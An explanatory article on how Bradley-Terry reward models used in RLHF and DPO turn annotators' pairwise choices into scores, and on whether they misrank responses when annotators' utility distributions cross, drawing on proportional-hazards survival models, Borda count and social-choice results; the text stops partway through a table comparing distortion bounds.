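# When annotators' utility distributions cross: what Bradley-Terry reward models assume and when they misrank responses

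## How comparisons become reward scores, and what it means for utilities to cross

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores to train the chatbot or to select among its outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities such as tact or humour, which people recognise easily but find hard to write down as a rule.

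The judgments are mostly comparisons in which an annotator, often a paid contractor, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. One dataset combines thousands of these choices from many annotators, and the reward model trained on it gives each response a single score. This works well where annotators broadly agree. It is less clear what score to give a response that some annotators love and others hate, or whether it should rank above or below one that everyone finds acceptable.

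*RRC* (2026) sorts current reward models into discriminative ones, which output a score directly, and generative ones, which write a verdict in words. The dispute over divided annotators concerns discriminative models. The most common type of discriminative model, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses a statistical model of choice called Bradley-Terry.

### From choices to scores

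*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair of responses. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor you were busy, and says professors have to deal with it. The annotator prefers the polite response, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

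*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe many later systems followed. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Lambert considers it an open question whether developers should treat the remaining disagreement as noise or as a signal.

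The record also omits how strongly each annotator preferred the chosen response. Some projects measure this on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the answers to a win or loss before training the reward model.

The Bradley-Terry model connects these wins and losses to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. The model puts the win rate of A over B, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn comparison prefers A, at

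P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, response A has a 50 percent chance of beating response B when their scores are equal, 73 percent when A's score is 1 higher, and 88 percent when it is 2 higher. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

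Ernst Zermelo developed the Bradley-Terry model for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Statisticians have since applied it to subjects as varied as wine tasting and journal citations, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts. The model can be derived from the rule that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This rule is a strong restriction, because the model must produce all 45 pairwise win rates among ten responses from nine score differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade of expressive power for economy. It also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more items by treating a ranking as a series of choices: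 first the best item, then the best of those left, and so on.

Fitting works by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice the training program takes each comparison, computes the probability that the current scores give to the choice the annotator actually made, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability:

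loss = −log P(winner beats loser).

It then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. Suppose the data contain only two responses, and 60 of 100 annotators chose A. The best-fitting lead for A is log(60/40), about 0.41, which reproduces the 60 percent win rate exactly. With more responses, the odds rule constrains the fit, which becomes a compromise among many win rates.

In real datasets, annotators typically compare a given pair of responses only once, not 100 times, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The reward model can learn from single votes because it is a neural network that computes each score from the text's features, so a vote on one response also changes the scores of similar ones. The 60–40 split then exists only implicitly, spread over many similar pairs that different people judged.

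The standard explanation for why the same pair can get different verdicts, which the Bradley-Terry formula itself doesn't provide, is that each response has one true value, and each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, then picks whichever response seems better. Sun and colleagues state that the formula follows if the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same scale for every response. Under this assumption, the values that annotators place on a response have a distribution of the same shape and width for every response, and a better response has that distribution shifted upwards, so the assumption doesn't fit a response that one group of annotators values highly and another group doesn't.

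### From scores to a trained chatbot

Once the reward model exists, developers train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Left to itself this would drag the chatbot towards strange text that happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, training maximises

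average score − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how much drift costs. This objective has an exact solution. The ideal chatbot produces each response with its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

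Because of the exponential, a small lead in reward has a large effect on the trained model's output. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With the lead of 0.41 from the 60–40 split, the ideal trained model produces A about 58 times as often as B, even though only 60% of annotators preferred A. Which response scores higher therefore matters a lot, even when the lead is small.

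Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards: if a chatbot were the ideal one for some set of scores, then the score of each response would equal

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so that term cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the training program can fit the chatbot itself to the annotators' choices with the same kind of loss as before. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. DPO does away with a stage of training, but it keeps the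 Bradley-Terry assumption, with the scores now implicit in the chatbot's probabilities.

### The spread of utilities behind one score

A response's utility for an annotator is the value that annotator gets from it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) write utility as a function of the response and a "hidden context" that affects the judgment but is not given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one such context, so a response has a distribution of utilities across everyone who might judge it. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, suggests thinking of utility as something like a rating on a five-point scale, which is sufficient here.

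Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke to open a wedding speech. The bland response is a harmless pun, and every annotator would rate it 3 out of 5. The polarizing response is a much riskier joke, which 60 percent of annotators would rate 5 and the other 40 percent would rate 1. (The 60–40 split is only for illustration.)

Three curves describe such a distribution. The cumulative distribution curve gives, for each utility level, the share of annotators whose utility is at or below that level. The survival curve gives the share above it, so the two add up to 100 percent. The term "survival" comes from the statistics of lifetimes, where the curve gives the share of patients or machines still going after a given time. Here, utility takes the place of time. The hazard curve gives the chance that an annotator's utility is at a given level, provided it is at least that high. On a continuous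 scale, the hazard is a rate, equal to the density of annotators at that level divided by the share above it. A high hazard is bad for a response, as it is for a patient, because it means that fewer of the annotators who reach that utility level go above it.

| Utility level | Bland: at or below | Polarizing: at or below | Bland: above | Polarizing: above | Bland: hazard | Polarizing: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
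| 1 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% | – | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |

The bland response's cumulative curve stays at 0 percent until utility 3, where it jumps to 100. The polarizing response's curve rises to 40 percent at 1, stays there until 5, and then rises to 100. The curves therefore cross at 3. From 1 to just below 3, the polarizing response has more annotators at or below each level, because 40 percent dislike it. From 3 to just below 5, the bland response has more. The hazards also switch order, with the polarizing response's hazard higher at 1 and the bland response's higher at 3.

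### Dominance, and what its absence means

Some pairs of responses are easy to order. If 60 percent of annotators rate a third joke 5 and the other 40 percent rate it 3, then at every level, the share of annotators who value it above that level is at least as large as the share for the pun, and at some levels it is larger. This relationship is called first-order stochastic dominance. The third joke dominates the risky joke too.

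A dominates B exactly when A's average is at least as high as B's under every increasing rescaling of utility, meaning any assignment of numbers to the levels that never gives a higher level a smaller number. If A dominates B and their distributions differ, A's average is strictly higher under any such rescaling that gives each level a different number.

The simplest way to rescale utility is to count everything above some level as 1 and everything else as 0. The average on that scale is the share of annotators above the level, which is the height of the survival curve there. Any increasing scale is a sum of such steps, some taller than others (a smooth scale needs infinitely many tiny ones). So if A's survival curve is nowhere lower than B's, A's average can't be lower on any increasing scale. If A's curve does dip below B's at some level, B has the higher average on the scale with its single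 step at that level.

Two responses cross when neither dominates the other, so for any crossing pair, one increasing scale gives the first response a higher average and another gives the second a higher average. On the ordinary five-point scale, the risky joke averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the pun averages 3. But if the people who love the risky joke love it only slightly more than they like the pun, so that a top rating is worth only 3.5, the risky joke's average drops to 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.5, below the pun's. In both cases 60 percent of annotators prefer the risky joke and 40 percent prefer the pun, so a Bradley-Terry fit to this pair gives the risky joke the same lead of 0.41.

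The risky joke's curve crosses the pun's as long as some annotators rate the joke 5 and others rate it 1, so changing the 60–40 split doesn't remove the crossing, even if the joke's fans make up 5 percent of the population or 95. Crossing means only that the order of the two responses depends on how much the different levels of utility are worth. It doesn't by itself show which response is better or that the reward model has ordered them wrongly.

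There are three main views on how a Bradley-Terry reward model handles a crossing pair and whether the result is a mistake. Nagpal argues that the model tacitly assumes proportional hazards (the survival curves of all responses are powers of one common curve), that crossing violates this assumption, and that the fitted scores will then probably misstate people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the problem to the scores ranking responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives, when average utility may be what matters. Others hold that ranking by win rate is adequate or even right. They can draw on Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only needs to put responses in the correct order.

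## The view that Bradley-Terry models assume proportional hazards

Medical statisticians usually use the Cox proportional hazards model to compare the distributions of survival times in two groups, such as treated and untreated patients in a drug trial. The model summarizes the difference in one number by assuming that one group's hazard is a fixed multiple of the other's at every moment. In July 2025 Nagpal, a researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, argued that models of human preference make the same assumption, with utility in place of time.

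The argument starts from a formula that the Cox model and Plackett-Luce share. At each death, the Cox model gives the probability that this patient, out of everyone still alive, would be the next to die. That probability is the patient's hazard multiplier, the exponential of a score, divided by the sum of the multipliers of everyone still alive. The product of these probabilities is the Cox partial likelihood. The part of the hazard that all patients share cancels out of every fraction, so only the order of the deaths matters. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking the same way. The probability that an item takes the next place is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all items not yet placed. With two items, both formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

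Statisticians who work with rankings have used this link for decades, though Nagpal describes it as relatively little known. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) points out that ordinary survival software can fit a ranking model if one enters each item's rank as its survival time. The paper applies this method to a survey of 475 physicians about which life-sustaining treatments they would be likely to withdraw. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as one of two ways to fit Plackett-Luce with standard statistical software.

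The conclusion about chatbot training is new. Nagpal argues that Bradley-Terry reward models and DPO can only represent preferences in which one response's utility distribution dominates the other's. He writes that they "likely will mis-estimate human preferences" when fitted to utilities that violate proportional hazards, and he expects this to happen with annotations on polarizing subjects. The paper is only a few pages long and reports no experiment. It supports the claim with the shared formula and a drawing of three utility distributions on a rating scale, two of which cross.

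Divided annotators probably violate proportional hazards. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, describe an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an unmeasured harmful gene. The treatment halves the hazard for both carriers and non-carriers, so hazards are proportional within each group. They are not proportional across all patients, because the treatment keeps more carriers alive and the treated survivors come to include a larger share of high-risk people than the untreated survivors do. The overall hazard ratio starts at 0.5, rises to about 0.73 and then falls back towards 0.5. Mixing the two groups breaks proportionality even though both respond identically to the treatment, so proportionality is even less likely to hold when some annotators love a response and others hate it.

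### Deriving Bradley-Terry from proportional hazards

Suppose every response's survival curve is a power of one common curve S, so that A's curve is S^a and B's is S^b, where a and b are called the responses' rates. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a response with a higher rate has fewer annotators above each utility level and is worse. It also has a higher hazard, and the ratio of A's hazard to B's is a/b at every utility level.

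Now draw one utility for each response, independently, and raise a threshold slowly from the bottom of the scale. As long as both utilities are still above the threshold, the chance that the next small step catches A is proportional to a, and the chance that it catches B is proportional to b. B is therefore caught first with probability b/(a + b), and in that case A has the higher utility and wins. The same result comes from adding up, over all levels, the chance that B's utility falls there while A's lies above. Writing s for the height of the common curve,

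P(A beats B) = ∫ s^a · b s^(b−1) ds = b / (a + b),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If each response's score is minus the logarithm of its rate, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

For example, suppose the common curve is that of a utility spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A has a rate of 1 and B a rate of 3. Half the annotators value A above 0.5, but only 12.5 percent (0.5 cubed) value B above it. A's win rate is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75, and its score is log 3 (about 1.10) higher than B's. The average utility is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

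A different common curve would change both averages but leave the win rate at 0.75. B's average still could not exceed A's, because curves that are powers of one another never cross, and the response with the lower rate dominates. So if proportional hazards hold, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average utility, on any increasing scale. This guarantee is the strongest argument for the proportional-hazards view, but it does not hold once curves cross.

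The derivation also assumes that the two utilities are independent. But one annotator usually judges both responses, and someone who enjoys one joke may well enjoy the other, so real comparisons can depart from the formula even when the responses' individual utility distributions have proportional hazards.

### Which end of the ranking comes first

As the threshold rises, it reaches the lowest utility first, so the Cox formula, applied to utilities, ranks items from the bottom up, whereas Plackett-Luce normally ranks them from the top down. Nagpal's equations match the two without reversing either. Each sum in his Cox formula covers the items whose utility is at least as high as the current item's, while each sum in his Plackett-Luce formula covers the items ranked at or below the current one. Allison and Christakis avoid this mismatch by treating the best rank as the earliest time. They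 also warn that the ranking model "is not reversible", meaning that reversing the ranking gives a different model, not just the same scores with their signs changed.

A proportional hazards model and a best-first Plackett-Luce model can have the same win rate for every pair but differ in how often the best of three responses comes top. Suppose the responses have rates 1, 2 and 3. Under proportional hazards, the rate-1 response comes top if the threshold passes the other two before it. The threshold can pass the rate-3 response first (probability 3/6) and then the rate-2 response (2/3), or the rate-2 response first (2/6) and then the rate-3 response (3/4). The total probability is 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.583. To match the pairwise win rates, the Plackett-Luce model must give the three responses weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the rate-1 response comes top with probability 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.545.

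Best-first Plackett-Luce needs the mirror condition, proportional reversed hazards, in which the cumulative distribution curves are powers of one common curve. The Gumbel noise in the standard explanation of Bradley-Terry supplies exactly this. For a response with score r, the share of annotators at or below utility u is

exp(−exp(−(u − r))) = [exp(−exp(−u))]^exp(r),

so each response's curve is the common Gumbel curve raised to the power exp(r). Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, restate a 1977 result of Yellott's that sorting independent Gumbel utilities from highest to lowest produces Plackett-Luce rankings.

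The best-first model is like a race. Shira (2026) explains in *Survey Statistics* that taking the exponential of a negated Gumbel variable gives an exponential waiting time, which has a constant hazard. Each response then has a random finishing time, and a higher utility means an earlier finish, so the best response tends to finish first. Hazards are proportional here too, but they are hazards of finishing. The bottom-up model is more like an endurance contest in which the last competitor left wins. Powell (2023), in *Generalizing the Elo rating system for multiplayer games and races*, prefers the bottom-up model for rating competitors and treats a competition as a series of rounds that each identify the worst one remaining.

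Nagpal could fix this error by replacing "hazards" with "reversed hazards". Under proportional reversed hazards, the cumulative curves are powers of one another, so they can't cross either, and the worry about polarizing responses would stand. The change makes no difference for pairs, which most reward models train on, because both conditions lead to Bradley-Terry. For the same reason, someone who fits Bradley-Terry to pairs has not assumed proportional hazards in particular.

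### Crossing responses that fit, and others that don't

Proportional hazards are sufficient for Bradley-Terry but not necessary. Hamilton and colleagues collect many derivations of the model, some of which don't require a response's utility to vary. Sun and colleagues note, for instance, that one can derive it by giving each response a fixed value and treating only the comparison as random.

With only two responses, the model can fit any win rate strictly between 0 and 1, as it did with the pun and the risky joke, because some difference in scores always produces that rate. According to the caption to Nagpal's figure, Plackett-Luce can't recover preferences for a crossing pair, which is wrong if "preferences" means win rates.

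Bradley-Terry can also fit larger sets of responses whose curves cross. Suppose the utilities of several responses are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and different spreads. All their curves cross at the average. The difference between any two utilities is symmetric around zero, so every win rate is one half. Equal scores fit these win rates perfectly and correctly reflect the equal averages. Rankings of three or more responses would reveal the problem better than pairs do. If one of three such responses has a far wider spread than the others, it ranks first almost half the time, but Plackett-Luce with equal scores predicts that it will do so a third of the time.

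Pairwise data can fail to fit a Bradley-Terry model only when the compared pairs form a loop of three or more responses. Xing (2026) gives the exact test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if the log odds of each response beating the next sum to zero around every loop. Under Bradley-Terry, each log odds is a difference between two scores, and these differences cancel around a loop.

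Adding a limerick to the example of the pun and the risky joke gives a loop of three comparisons to test. Half the annotators rate the limerick 4 and half rate it 2, so it ties with the pun, which everyone rates 3. The risky joke gets a 5 from 60% of annotators and a 1 from the rest, so it beats both the pun and the limerick 60–40. All three curves cross one another, but the log odds around the loop are 0.41 for the risky joke over the pun, 0 for the pun over the limerick and −0.41 for the limerick over the risky joke. These add up to zero, so Bradley-Terry fits exactly.

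If only 40 percent of annotators rate the limerick 4, the pun beats it 60–40 and the total becomes 0.41. Under the odds rule, the risky joke should then beat the limerick at 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69 percent of the time, but the true figure is still 60. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives win rates of about 57, 57 and 63 percent, when all three should be 60. But a misfit doesn't have to cause misranking, since the scores here still put the risky joke first, the pun second and the limerick last, the same order as their average ratings (3.4, 3 and 2.8).

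Bradley-Terry can also fit poorly when utility distributions don't cross. Suppose three responses have normally distributed utilities with equal spread, and each averages one standard deviation higher than the next. This is the Thurstone model, which Sun and colleagues present as the Gaussian alternative to Bradley-Terry. Each response dominates the one below it. The best beats the middle one 76 percent of the time, the middle one beats the worst equally often, and the best beats the worst 92.1 percent of the time. Given those first two rates, Bradley-Terry would require the third to be 91.0 percent. The gap is small, and Allison and Christakis report that normal and Gumbel models typically give very similar results. But the example shows that dominance is a weaker condition than proportional hazards, and that a failed cycle test doesn't prove that the distributions cross.

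Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. Loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and would produce at least 4.2 percent with a probability of about 0.008. The departure from Bradley-Terry is therefore probably real, but it is small. After a correction for noise, a single score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing suspects that voters notice some differences more easily than others, and warns that pooling votes across prompts and people can create loops by itself.

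The Arena can run this test because users compare each pair of chatbots many times. A typical reward-model dataset has only one vote per pair of responses, far too few to estimate the log odds around a loop. To check for misfit on polarizing prompts, a developer would need many annotators to judge the same three or more responses.

### What happens to a Cox fit when hazards are not proportional

Survival statisticians have studied what happens when they fit a single hazard ratio to groups whose hazard ratio changes over time. Struthers and Kalbfleisch showed in 1986 that the estimate still converges to a fixed value as the data grow, which an equation defines implicitly. Duroux, Chauvel and O'Quigley (2016) give the equation in *Conditional survival given covariates and marginal survival*. In a two-group trial, the value is the ratio at which the model's expected share of treated patients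 among the dead matches the true share, averaged over all the deaths that the study observes.

The estimated hazard ratio is roughly an average of the changing ratio, but it depends on which deaths the study observes. Statisticians call patients censored if they leave a trial early or are still alive when it ends, because all anyone knows is that they survived for at least a certain time. A short trial gives more weight to early hazards than a long one does. If the hazards cross, so that a treatment is harmful at first and helpful later, a short trial can favour the control group and a longer trial the treatment. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, conclude that two trials with identical hazards but different censoring will estimate different things, so neither ratio can be assumed to apply to the other population. O'Neill (1986), in *Inconsistency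 of the misspecified proportional hazards model*, gives a realistic example in which the errors from wrongly assuming proportional hazards are quite large.

This problem does not arise for a single pair of responses, because the annotator gives a verdict wherever the two utilities lie, so no part of the utility scale goes unobserved. From a single pair, Bradley-Terry estimates the odds that one response beats the other. Even when hazards cross, these odds can be read as an average hazard ratio that weights each moment by the product of the two survival curves. *Delayed treatment effects* is one of several papers that use this ratio.

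*Delayed treatment effects, treatment switching and heterogeneous patient populations* explains that with that weighting, the average ratio equals the odds that a random patient from one group outlives a random patient from the other. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* adds that this average, unlike the Cox ratio, does not depend on censoring.

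In the two-joke example, the risky joke has a hazard of 40 percent at utility 1, where both responses still have all their annotators, so it contributes 0.4. The pun has a hazard of 100 percent at utility 3, but only 60 percent of the risky joke's annotators are left, so it contributes 0.6. The ratio of the pun's contribution to the risky joke's is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and its logarithm is the same lead of 0.41 as before.

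The analogy works better for the choice of pairs. Xing shows that when the win rates fail the cycle test, the Bradley-Terry scores are a compromise that depends on how often the dataset contains each pair. Suppose now that only 12 percent of annotators rate the limerick 4 and the rest rate it 2. The risky joke still beats both of the others 60–40, while the pun beats the limerick 88–12. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best fit puts the pun above the risky joke, because the pun gains so much from its easy wins over the limerick. If half of all comparisons are between the pun and the risky joke, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the risky joke comes out on top. No annotator has changed their mind about anything. (These win rates are almost the same as those in an example of Xing's, which explains them by uneven attention instead of divided tastes.)

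Two developers could therefore hire the same annotators, show them different mixtures of pairs and get opposite rankings, much as two trials can disagree because they ran for different lengths of time. But censoring affects a Cox ratio whenever the hazards are not proportional, even with only two groups, whereas the mixture of pairs affects Bradley-Terry scores only when the win rates fail the cycle test. With enough data, the mixture makes no difference to the first version of the limerick, which half the annotators liked, even though all three curves cross. Survival research gives developers a reason to check which pairs they collect, but it doesn't establish that crossing by itself distorts the scores.

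## The view that the fault is ranking by win rate instead of average utility

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. It asks users which responses they find more helpful, and some of the responses discuss the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. The reward model therefore gives the grant information a low score, and the trained chatbot mentions it less. This is slightly better for most users, but low-income students lose advice they need about paying for college.

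Siththaranjan and colleagues use this invented example to explain what they think goes wrong when annotators differ. They suggest that 80 percent of the users might be high-income. If, for illustration, reading about the grant lowers a high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises a low-income student's by 10, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Yet the response that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of its comparisons with the one that doesn't.

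This explanation doesn't depend on hazards or on a poor fit, since Bradley-Terry reproduces the 80–20 split exactly. The trouble is that comparisons count heads and leave out intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators reported their utilities as numbers, and a model learned to predict those numbers by least squares, its scores would converge on average utility. The grant information would then come out ahead. (Whether average utility is the right standard is itself in dispute.)

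### Why the scores follow Borda count

For two responses, the one with the higher win rate gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for larger sets, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average win rate against the others. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a separate, unconstrained score for each response.

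The proof looks at the point where fitting stops. Raising A's score lowers the loss on comparisons that A won and increases it on those that A lost. At the best fit, the two effects cancel, which happens when

average over C of 1 / (1 + exp(r(C) − r(A))) = average over C of P(A beats C).

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for A, and the right side is A's actual Borda count. If every response also counts as tying with itself, A and B are compared with the same set of responses. The predicted average then depends only on a response's own score and rises with it. So if A has a higher Borda count than B, A also has a higher score.

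The fit only has to match these averages, so individual win rates can be wrong. In the earlier example where the risky joke's true win rates were both 60 percent, the fitted rates were 57 and 63 percent, which average 60.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the balancing condition to Zermelo's work on tournaments. They also give a proof that allows some responses to appear more often than others, as long as the developer draws both members of each pair independently from the same pool. Borda count then gives more weight to the opponents that appear more often.

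This explains why the mixture of pairs could reverse a ranking when only 12 percent of annotators rated the limerick 4. When all three responses are equally common, the pun's Borda count is 59 percent and the risky joke's is 57 percent, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. If a developer draws the limerick half as often as each of the others, the result is the other mixture, in which half of all comparisons were between the pun and the risky joke. The pun's Borda count is then 54 percent and the risky joke's is 56 percent.

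The average ratings are 3.4 for the risky joke, 3 for the pun and 2.24 for the limerick, whatever the mixture. With equal mixing, the reward model wrongly ranks the pun above the risky joke, even though a majority prefers the risky joke and its average is higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case to prove that misranking can happen even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair.

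Near-copies of a response can have the same effect as a change in the mixture. A chatbot often writes one answer in many slightly different wordings, and each wording counts as another opponent. Adding ten paraphrases of the limerick would raise the pun's win rate without changing anyone's opinion of any joke. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and others that standard Bradley-Terry reward learning is sensitive to near-copies in this way.

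The theorem doesn't describe every real reward model. Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training, and Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. That would rank the risky joke first again, because it beats both of the others, but it wouldn't raise the rank of the Pell Grant information.

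Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and others that a model whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features can score a response below one that every annotator considers worse. Borda count can't do this, so the error comes from the restriction on the scores and would add to any error from counting how many annotators prefer each response.

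### Percentiles instead of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe Borda count in a way that shows what happens to strong preferences. For one annotator, a response's percentile is the share of all responses that the annotator values less, with ties counting half. If annotators always choose the response they value more, this percentile is also the chance that the response wins when this annotator compares it with a random opponent. Averaging over annotators gives the response's Borda count:

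Borda count of A = average over annotators of A's percentile.

Average utility is the same calculation with utilities in place of percentiles. Unlike utilities, percentiles flatten out at the extremes. If one annotator's utilities for the possible responses follow a normal distribution, a response that moves from the average to one standard deviation above it gains 34 percentile points, while moving from two standard deviations above to three gains only 2. A low-income student may value the grant information ten times as much as the next best response, but the percentile of that information among the student's possible responses can't exceed 100.

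Borda count therefore gives very high and very low values less weight than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

Halpern and colleagues write that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses and ranks polarizing ones lower. This is fair when the comparison is with a rule that counts only first choices. Compared with average utility, however, Borda count discounts both strong dislike and strong enthusiasm, so it can err in either direction. It undervalues the Pell Grant information because the minority who want it care far more than the majority who don't. It overvalues a response when the people who dislike it feel more strongly than those who like it.

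### Annotators who sometimes choose the response they like less

People's inconsistent choices carry some information about how strongly they feel. Someone with a strong preference will nearly always choose the response they prefer, while someone with a slight preference will often choose the other one. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) models this by giving each annotator a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are that annotator's own utilities.

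This helps only a little, as their example with two types of user shows. Suppose 70 percent of users gain 1 unit of utility from a new response, compared with a default response, and 30 percent lose 4. The first group chooses the new response 73.1 percent of the time and the second group 1.8 percent of the time, so

win rate = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517,

average utility = 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

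The reward model scores the new response about 0.07 higher than the default, although the new response makes users worse off on average. If the starting model produced the two responses equally often, a chatbot fully optimized with a drift penalty of 0.1, as in the earlier example, would produce the new response twice as often as the default.

If the minority lost 100 units instead of 4, the average utility would fall to −29.3, but the win rate would only fall to 0.512. The minority already rejects the response almost every time, so its votes can hardly reflect the larger loss. Aouad and colleagues point out that the harm from this kind of misranking has no upper limit.

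Their more general result covers many responses at once. It assumes that each response has a list of numerical features, such as the values in a language model's last layer, and that an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The annotator's weights form a preference vector, and a longer vector means stronger preferences. The average of all the annotators' vectors gives the average utility of every response. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the Bradley-Terry fit points in the direction of a different average,

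fitted vector ∝ average over annotators of (w × preference vector),

where w is the average, over the compared pairs, of p(1 − p), and p is the annotator's probability of choosing the first response. This product is 0.25 when the annotator is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 when the annotator is 99 percent certain. Annotators with strong preferences are rarely undecided, so their vectors get small weights.

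Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, the people who care most have no influence on the fit. Their formula doesn't imply this. For very strong preferences, w shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the annotator's vector, so the product of the two levels off instead of vanishing. If the feature differences are independent and have a variance of 1, an annotator with a vector of length 10 pulls the fit about 1.9 times as hard as one with a vector of length 1, and no annotator can pull it twice as hard as the latter.

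The reweighting can make the reward model reward a feature that the population doesn't value on average. Aouad and colleagues give a numerical example with two equally large groups and two features, which could be accuracy and humour. The first group gives accuracy a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1. The second group doesn't care about accuracy and gives humour a weight of 1. The average weight is therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for humour. But the fit discounts the first group more because its preferences are stronger overall. As a result, humour gets about 23 percent as much weight as accuracy. The reward model would then give a higher score to a response that is much funnier and slightly less accurate, although its average utility is lower.

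### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility of the chatbot the method produces, taken for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, while a distortion of 3 means that for some population, the method achieves only a third of the highest possible average utility.

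They measure utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and, like Aouad and colleagues, give each user a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (user's utility for A − user's utility for B))).

The number β, which they call the temperature, sets how reliably users choose the response they prefer. (Researchers also use β for the drift penalty, which is unrelated.) At β = 0, users are equally likely to choose either response. If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite in 1 percent of comparisons between the two, β is about 4.6.

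Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with an alternative from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Nash learning models the win rate of every response over every other, instead of scoring each response, and treats these win rates as the payoffs in a game between two chatbots. It then looks for a chatbot whose responses win at least half the time against any rival's. Such a chatbot may have to choose randomly among several responses.

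| | Chatbot free to change completely | Chatbot must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or DPO | between about β and a multiple of β² | grows at least exponentially with β |
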